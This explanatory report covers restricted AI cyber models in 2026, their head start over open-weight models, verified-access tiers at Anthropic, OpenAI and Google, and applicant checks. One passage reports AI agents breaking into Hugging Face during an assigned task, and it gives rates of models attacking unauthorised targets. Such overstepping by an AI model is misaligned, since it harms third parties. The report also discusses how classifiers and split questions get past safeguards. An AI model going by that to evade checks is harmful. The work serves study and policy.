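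Some of the later money has gone towards fixing software flaws. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which organisations can use to help draft patches but not to pay volunteers to review them. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, took a more direct approach with its Lightwell project, which had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

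### What a head start is worth

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Glasswing gave defenders a "window of time" before similar models became widely available or reached malicious users. Finding a vulnerability in that window protects people only if someone writes a patch and users install it before the window closes.

Suppose Mythos found a flaw in mid-April, review took a month and the maintainer then took the full 90 days to patch it. The patch would have come out in mid-August. Users would have had almost twelve weeks to install it before 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If Mythos had found the flaw in mid-August instead, the patch would have come out on the same schedule in mid-December, more than a month after the weights were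 published.

Once developers publish a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version and exploit the flaw before users update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for a web browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. Public discussion of a suspected bug can reveal as much as a patch. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build exploits from such clues, so keeping a flaw quiet until its patch is ready offers less protection than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects need to write and release patches faster.

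Defenders can use a head start for more than patching individual flaws. Many Glasswing partners check new code with Mythos before they release it, which keeps some flaws from reaching users. Anthropic also advises organisations to require more than a password at login and to keep detailed logs. These measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, and they remain useful after attackers catch up.

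It is hard to tell how much harm Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But one would also expect few attacks if defenders had patched the flaws in time. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how often attackers use similar flaws that Anthropic did not find.

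The number of flaws discovered can overwhelm defenders. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public at once, including some in the software-development service GitLab, that people began to talk of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency security teams were under strain, but takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into repairing software. That may be right, but it also means that many organisations were still catching up a few days before Moonshot published the weights.

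### How long it lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a head start can last. Estimates of the lag differ because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared.

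| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best US open model, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
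| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |

Mozilla's figure comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which found similar lags in two sets of data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses tests collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI had put the cyber lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it judged that its July estimate still broadly held.

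The cyber estimates are the relevant ones for Glasswing, and they are longer than the general ones. A developer that looked only at general ability would expect attackers to catch up sooner than they do. With another capability, attackers could catch up faster than the general estimates suggest, so each capability needs its own estimate.

Raschka's method also leaves out part of the head start. It compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and Mythos was never publicly available. Glasswing's first partners had access to it by 7 April. Assuming that Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, they had just under seven months before anyone could download a similar model. The 150 organisations that joined in June had about five months.

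In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class in six to twelve months, between 2 December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot had a model of this class about a month before the forecast period began, and that model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

Anthropic was therefore roughly right about the timing of the first such release, if slightly late. It is too early to say whether "many" companies will follow. OpenAI was never far behind. AISI attributes some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in spring 2026. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also restricted to vetted defenders. Anthropic never precisely defined a Mythos-class model, and AISI's simulated networks do not show whether Kimi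 K3.1 Pro is as good at other tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in a large program.

Restricting a model protects very little once an equivalent open model exists. Anthropic has since developed stronger versions of Mythos, and each could give its users a new head start, but only on flaws that the open model cannot find. If defenders have not finished fixing the flaws found with the earlier model, they begin the next round with a backlog that attackers can already exploit.

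### The pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued two months earlier that developers should slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents Anthropic's latest measures as first steps towards rules that the law should impose on every leading developer.

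The pause brings back a condition Anthropic had set for Mythos. In April, the company said it wanted to offer such models to everyone eventually, but first needed better ways to detect and block their most dangerous output. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 were a first step, but they blocked defenders as well as attackers, and a more precise filter would block fewer defenders.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Delaying training postpones the capability itself, at least at Anthropic, while pausing release limits who can use a capability that already exists.

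Neither measure binds other companies. If a rival publishes an equally capable model during the pause, attackers can use that one, and Anthropic's customers will have gone without for little benefit. Amodei's answer is that competitors tend to copy a safety measure when Anthropic adopts it and recruits choose the company because of it. This may influence companies that compete for the same staff and customers, but it is less likely to influence a developer abroad that publishes its weights. The pause is most useful if better filters arrive before open-weight models catch up, and Anthropic has made the end of the pause depend on the quality of those filters rather than on a date.

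### Keeping discoveries secret

Developers can restrict a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and told the US government about them. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked both companies to pause this research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

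In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The case for secrecy is stronger for a weakness in an encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw, because repair can take much longer. A maintainer can fix a faulty line of code in one program, but if an encryption method is weak, every program and device that relies on it may need a replacement, and so may the systems they communicate with. Publishing the weakness early would reveal it to attackers when defenders might need years to remove it.

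The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that secrecy can last that long. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A rival doesn't have to steal a mathematical result if its own model can find it. The open-weight lag suggests that this could happen within months, although the lag may be different for cryptography than for hacking.

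Her objection is stronger against a long pause than against a short period of secrecy. Restricting the findings for a few months could give standards bodies and major software companies time to start preparing replacements. But people outside the two companies have to do that work, and they need to know enough about the weakness to do it. If only a very small group has the findings, defenders may learn of the problem no sooner than attackers do.

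### Defenders left outside

Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. Most of the rest could benefit only indirectly. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in an operating system the hospital uses, but this doesn't help with flaws in specialised medical software whose maker is not a partner, or with mistakes in the hospital's own network setup.

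Anthropic's method of choosing partners makes this gap hard to avoid. If the aim is to protect the most people while giving access to the fewest users, it makes sense to pick companies whose software reaches 100 million people. A single hospital or town water company will rarely reach that threshold, even though an attack on it could kill people. Anthropic has not named most of the partners that joined in June, so outsiders cannot tell how many are in poorer countries. The US export-control order later that month also shut out foreign nationals.

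Organisations with access can pass on what they learn. Large American banks in the programme shared findings with community and regional banks that had no access (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic originally required partners to keep their findings within the programme. By the June expansion, it allowed them to tell regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Sharing helps when several organisations have the same flaw, but a bank without access won't learn from other banks' findings about weaknesses in software that only it uses.

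Large companies depend on code from independent maintainers, who rarely have a company's money or staff. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted companies can use OpenAI's restricted model to examine open-source code, while the people who maintain that code are left "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". Maintainers get the reports but may not have the model that produced them, which makes the reports harder to check. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for access and offers them its scanner, but they still have to find the time.

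Since August, Anthropic has also offered the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Business customers can have it scan their code through Claude Security, and security companies can build it into their products. The user receives a list of flaws or suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This seems a good compromise for routine repair, since it reaches many more defenders at much less risk. It is less useful to someone investigating an unusual attack, who needs to ask questions the product's designers did not foresee. It also reaches only those who can pay for the product.

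### Leaks and stolen weights

Expanding a restricted programme brings in more defenders but also creates more ways for access to leak. Even a partner that passes Anthropic's security checks may have a careless or dishonest employee who shares an account, or a computer that an intruder might break into. Giving partners only the model's results reduces this risk, because someone who takes over an account cannot give the model arbitrary instructions.

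The findings are valuable to attackers too. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would spare them the search, and by November Anthropic's open-source work alone had produced thousands. To reveal as little as possible, Anthropic's ledger shows only a date and a hash for each flaw until a maintainer receives a report. The hash is a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can check those details against the hash once Anthropic publishes them. This lets Anthropic prove what it had found without revealing the flaw early. But the reviewers, maintainers and partners who know the details still have to protect them, and for longer when repairs are slow.

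Theft of the weights would be more serious than a leaked account or report. Glasswing partners send their requests to Anthropic or to cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they do not need a copy of the model. An intruder at a partner could use the model only until somebody noticed and closed the account, but someone who stole the weights could use it as freely as if they had downloaded an open model. The public would still not have a copy, and if the theft went unnoticed, defenders would keep planning repairs as if they still had a head start.

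## How do the current programmes for verified cybersecurity users work?

Under the current programmes, most customers get a model with strict safeguards, while verified security professionals get the same model, or a closely related one, with looser safeguards. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. If the provider approves them, it relaxes the safeguards on their accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all running programmes of this kind by late 2026.

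### One model, two sets of safeguards

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model under two names. Fable's safeguards are deliberately cautious, and a vetted user can get an answer from Mythos to a request that Fable would block. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and it is still trying to reduce false alarms about ordinary secure coding.

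This arrangement lets the provider withdraw the looser safeguards from an account without cutting off the customer's ordinary use. But since Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, an unvetted user who bypasses Fable's safeguards gets something close to what vetted users have.

A provider can turn off the classifiers around a model for one account, but the refusal training in the weights remains, so the model still refuses some requests. OpenAI measured the difference in August 2026 with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer ones removed, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

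One of the test prompts asked for a tool to bypass the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies stored by Chrome. A stolen cookie can let an intruder into someone's accounts without a password, so both red teams and thieves might want such a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without its outer safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. For the most sensitive work, a provider therefore has to change the model as well as the filters around it.

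### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one level of access. It was free, and Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for members, but the program did not include Mythos. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the approval email for the company Fintable, which joined in September 2026, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work among the activities that the safeguards would no longer block by default. In a penetration test, someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker, partly to see whether the defenders notice. A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

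On 6 October, Anthropic merged this programme with Project Glasswing. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards on the models differ by tier. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, writing rules to detect intruders, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
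| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of experience in security testing | The same, plus authority to test critical systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Maximum users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

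Defense Access is for people who respond to attacks and repair flaws, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers. An individual's approval covers only that person. Red Team Access is for organisations that mainly attack systems with permission, and for in-house teams that do this at larger companies.

Few organisations need Specialized Access. Running a power station does not by itself qualify a company, because most of its security staff do defensive work, which Defense Access covers. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to attack such systems and that the tier below is too restrictive. Anthropic and the US government review applicants together. The former Glasswing partners moved into this tier without applying again, although many of them had mainly used Mythos to look for flaws in their own code. A newcomer doing the same work would probably not get this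 level of access.

Some uses are banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request whose author states a malicious purpose. The last ban will catch only attackers careless enough to reveal their purpose. The ban on denial-of-service attacks is the most awkward, because companies sometimes pay testers to find out how much traffic their systems can take.

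An organisation can meet the listed conditions and still be turned down. In the October version of the rules, Anthropic said it considers whether an applicant's main business is defence, whether it can confirm what the applicant does, and whether someone could divert the access or force the applicant to hand it over. It is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

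### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with five employees wants to use Mythos. It needs Red Team Access, because Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits. It must use Anthropic's Enterprise plan or API, since the cheaper Team plan offers only Defense Access. An administrator applies for the whole firm through an online portal, giving its legal name, address and registration number and proving their own identity. They also describe the firm's work and confirm that the firm follows the tier's security rules, which include background checks on staff.

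The firm then has to show that it really does this kind of testing. An established firm needs only one of four credentials in its own name:

- a place on the list of organisations that may assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams
- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw
- a recognised accreditation for testers, such as CREST.

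If the five-person firm has none of these, it can use a route for smaller companies. The firm must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security, such as OSCP. It also needs a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

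These conditions favour firms with a track record. A two-person company that opened six months ago cannot use the small-firm route, however skilled its founders are. It could still qualify with one recent credit for finding a flaw. This exception is sensible because the credit is direct evidence of skill and a new firm can earn one. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval.

The administrator cannot change the application after sending it. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. The decision on Red Team Access should take two weeks, but in early December Anthropic said these reviews were taking longer because of high demand. At the launch in October, it had aimed to answer every application within seven business days. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

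Access still has to be switched on after approval. If the firm uses the API, an administrator does this by setting up a separate workspace, adding the testers and turning on the new tier there. Only people on the team named in the application may join. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under the cap. This could be a problem for a large consultancy but is unlikely to be one for a firm of five.

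At this point the firm can use Mythos only on its own systems, but its business is testing other people's, so it needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls external use. The firm would register a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and review the results. Customers receive a finished report and never send prompts or see the model's raw output. The firm explains how the service works and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility for it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm can register its service as soon as it has any tier, without waiting for Red Team Access.

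The firm can now take on a job. A hotel chain might authorise the firm to attack its booking website, and a tester could ask Mythos to find a way in and write an exploit that proves the flaw is real. The tester checks the result and reports it to the hotel chain. If the firm later wants to offer a different service, it must apply again. It can be removed from the programme if it serves customers without approval.

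Rules for products are stricter, because customers use a product themselves. Users of a constrained product cannot direct the model or see its raw output. An example is a scanner that returns only a list of flaws. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for constrained products, but by early December it was accepting them for defensive ones. It still had no application route for products that let customers write their own prompts. This fits its view, from August, that direct access to the model carries the most risk.

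### OpenAI from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and changed its scheme several times. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered legitimate work, and said the scheme would reduce this problem. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

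OpenAI then began to train separate models for security work. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, appeared in April. In May the company offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that this model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). The full version followed in June, when about 30 partners had access, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial.

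In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red covers advanced work such as penetration testing and developing exploits, and gives access to the specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The table shows how access to some of OpenAI's models differed at the end of November, according to its published rules.

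| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies only the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both. Members of Daybreak Blue who want fewer refusals have to use an older or less capable model, because the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same safeguards for them as for everyone else. Anthropic's lowest tier therefore looks better for an independent researcher, though how much better depends on what Mythos still refuses to do at that tier.

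OpenAI's entry conditions are also less precise than Anthropic's, because OpenAI does not list the certificates or length of trading it would accept. It may ask about an organisation's identity, security capabilities and intended work, and it also weighs how much the applicant could do for cybersecurity in general. A small firm therefore can't tell in advance whether it is likely to qualify, which makes Daybreak a weaker example of accountable access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* adds that applicants must be willing to share extended personal information.

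Approved members have to switch Daybreak on before they send a request; otherwise the standard safeguards apply. This keeps an organisation's ordinary use under the standard safeguards and limits the looser ones to security work. Members may test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it. They may not resell their access or put it into anything that customers use. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to build its models into their products and services.

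### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, to a much smaller group. At first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and by default their API requests had to come from approved networks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. At the end of November, customers still needed separate approval. This first stage was closer to restricted than to accountable access, because a firm that had already passed the checks for Red still had to wait for OpenAI to choose it.

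OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge how dangerous a model's abilities could be. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, one level lower. GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, is also rated Critical, but OpenAI offers it to customers who haven't passed a security check. The rating therefore doesn't determine who can use a model. OpenAI relies on Astra's safeguards to make general availability acceptable.

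The early results explain the caution. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to examine the Linux kernel, and their automated system identified 1,724 flaws (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*, 2026). They developed working exploits for 948 of them, of which 588 were previously unknown (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many. An attacker would need an ordinary account on the machine to use any of these exploits, but could then take full control of it. The researchers also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, many of which Mozilla has fixed.

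It is less clear how much of this depends on the restricted model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, a security company that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model could break into the best-protected targets in OpenAI's tests. Results for an earlier pair of models were also mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse at a task that combined finding flaws with writing good reports about them. If these results are typical, verified users benefit more from the model refusing less than from any gain in skill.

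A model that refuses less can also do damage that its user never intended. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. Checking the user's identity does nothing to prevent this. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets, and tested it by surrounding a difficult task with other services that were easy to break into. The model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no violations. However, a model working on a real network would meet situations that the test did not include.

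### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without its cyber guardrails, Shao reports. Google launched Argon in late September 2026 and offered it to defenders first. Google had previously emphasised a small, cheap model that could scan large amounts of code repeatedly. A company may want the cheap model to scan every change to its software and need the stronger one for only a few difficult flaws.

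Google gives defenders its general model with fewer restrictions, which is closer to Anthropic's approach than to OpenAI's separate line of cyber models. How much this helps defenders depends on what Google means by "guardrails". If Google removes only the outer filters, the model may still refuse many requests for advanced work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Google also gave defenders access first, so they get a short head start over other customers even if the model later becomes widely available.

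### Who has got in, and what they have found

Few figures exist on how many people these programmes have admitted. The main ones are Glasswing's 200 or so members, the 30 or so partners that had GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and what Shao calls a small handful of customers at the start of GPT-6 Cyber. Some members publicise their acceptance. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company ArmorCode joined Anthropic's programme in August to study whether flaws are exploitable. Secure.com, another security company, announced its acceptance in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* and published a report that it calls the first public map of how the industry uses this access. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise acceptance but not rejection, so these announcements cannot show how hard it is to get in.

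The best figures on results come from Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

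These numbers count the flaws discovered, many of which may remain unpatched. Anthropic (2026) said in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The numbers also come from large organisations that Anthropic hand-picked, so they show what a strong model can do for a company with a big security team, but little about the independent researchers and small firms that the new tiers are meant to reach.

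### Work the safeguards still block

Approved users still meet refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for verified defenders, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers complained about it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which members of Daybreak Red can use, completed 95.0%. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol for members of Daybreak Blue completed only 2.0%, but the test covers work that Blue is not meant for. OpenAI has not reported a similar figure for everyday defensive tasks, which would be a better measure of whether Blue works.

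Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users' permitted work while it improves them. It adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so a tester who works for a hospital or laboratory could also be blocked by the biology safeguards. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud service also wait about five business days after approval. On Amazon Bedrock, one of these services, only organisations with an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rule could join.

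None of the three companies publishes the figures needed to judge its programme properly. The most important missing ones are:

- how many people and organisations apply for each tier, and how many the company accepts
- how long reviews take in practice, as opposed to the target
- how often safeguards block permitted work by approved users
- how many approved users the company has caught misusing their access.

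The first two would show whether small firms can realistically get in. The others would show what the checks achieve and whether approved users can do the work they applied to do. Without them, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a programme admits almost everyone or almost nobody.

### The cost of failing to qualify

A defender who is turned down can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. That may be enough for a company that mainly writes software. But a testing firm without access is at a serious disadvantage, because its rivals may be able to do in an afternoon what takes its own staff a week. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models too.

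Independent researchers also don't normally have access to Anthropic's Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, though individuals have long found flaws that large companies miss. A researcher with Defense Access may check whether a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires the tier above. The two tasks are hard to separate, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to prove that it is dangerous.

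Providers can remove financial obstacles more easily. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups including local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. This will help organisations that qualify but cannot pay, though not new firms whose obstacle is the lack of a track record.

Since November, anyone who fails to qualify has also been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. A testing firm or an attacker that Anthropic rejected can run it on suitable hardware without applying to anyone, though they would miss any improvements in later versions of Mythos.

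## How can a provider tell who is asking, and why?

A provider can easily find out who someone is and, with more effort, where they work and what they can do. It cannot observe why they want a model's help, so it has to infer their purpose from those facts, from the applicant's account and from the owner of whatever system the applicant plans to test. Any check will therefore let in some malicious users and turn away some honest ones. Since honest applicants are probably far more numerous, most of the people it turns away will be honest.

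### Four things a check can establish

A provider can check whether an applicant is a real person who has not already applied under another name, whether they belong to the organisation they name, whether they have the skill or role they claim, and whether someone with authority has approved this particular use. An applicant can pass any three of these checks and fail the fourth.

To show that they are real people, users usually provide a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for the physical document, rejects scans and photocopies, and says that users may have to take a selfie with their phone. The selfie lets the checker compare the applicant's face with the one on the document. It is harder to tell whether an applicant has already registered under another identity, since people can hold passports from two countries or change their names.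 This matters most after a ban, because a provider has to recognise a returning user to keep them out. Even a perfect identity check does not establish a person's job or plans.

For an organisation, the usual evidence is an entry in a business registry and an email account at the organisation's own domain. A registry entry proves that a company exists, but not what it does or who controls it. An email account proves that the applicant has a mailbox there, but contractors and interns may have one too, and the employer may not know about the application. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but between five and seven did not state who would be liable for the use. Lavinda calls the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it for research the "authorization gap".

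Evidence of skill, such as exam certificates and past test reports, does not prove good intentions. An experienced criminal might pass a skills check that a hospital's only IT technician would fail. The check does keep out amateurs, who may gain the most from a model that does the difficult parts for them.

The best evidence that a use is authorised is written permission from the system's owner that specifies what the tester may attack and when. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A team confirms this when it applies, before it has planned most of its tests, so the confirmation is a promise about future conduct.

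Some research institutions go further and approve each project. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, in which approved users run their programs where the protected data is kept and can take out only results that pass a check. According to the paper, these environments usually follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. An AI provider could likewise approve a tester once and then ask for the system owner's permission before each job. That would suit a penetration test booked weeks ahead, but it would be too slow for a team responding to an intrusion in progress.

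### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul proposes combining such checks with a system that decides, answer by answer, what each user may see. It refuses doubtful requests by default and works in four steps:

1. Experts sort dual-use knowledge into categories by subject and risk. They split broad topics into smaller parts, because some parts of working with a dangerous microbe are routine in many laboratories and others are not.
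2. The provider chooses a credential for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge requires none, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system compares that category with the user's credentials. If they match, the user gets the answer. If not, the system refuses and names the missing credential. When it is unsure of the category, it can keep a fuller log and send the answer for review before releasing it.

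A vaccine designer who asks about viral surface proteins would have to prove their biosafety training before getting an answer. An attacker who splits a forbidden question into ordinary-looking ones would need the same proof for each sensitive part. The system also classifies answers, which helps because a useful answer has to contain the sensitive material even when the question is worded to hide it.

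Wybitul argues that the system can be a pure gain for users if the provider demands credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse, because a user who declines the check is no worse off than before. This is right about usefulness, but safety could suffer slightly, because a malicious person with a genuine certificate would now get answers that the provider used to refuse to everyone. Wybitul replies that the provider can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all such people, but nobody has tested this claim.

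The sorting step is also untested. Wybitul describes three ways to do it and acknowledges that nobody has validated any of them for sorting answers by risk:

- The provider could train separate models with different knowledge. This would be hard to defeat, because a user could not extract what a model never learned, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could store each sensitive subject in its own module inside one model, and check the user's credentials whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. This method exists only in theory.
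- It could use classifiers, which providers already run. But a classifier is often less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference.

Some knowledge may also resist sorting because harmless work depends on every part of it.

To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul searched the topics of a million anonymised Claude conversations for words such as "virus" and "immune". Topics that might concern the biology of disease made up 0.85% of the total, so even a crude system that required a check for all of them would affect less than 1% of requests. But biology of any kind made up only 2.98%, so the same system would affect more than a quarter of biology requests. The sample came from free and individual paid accounts, and may not reflect how laboratories use the model.

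The cybersecurity programmes now running mostly assign a tier to a person, team or workspace, rather than requiring a different credential for each kind of answer. This is simpler to build, but a tester approved for one kind of advanced work usually gets access to everything else in the tier.

### What banks have found

Banks must ask their customers similar questions under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that banks must verify their clients' identities, find out who really owns a company, and understand the purpose of the business relationship.

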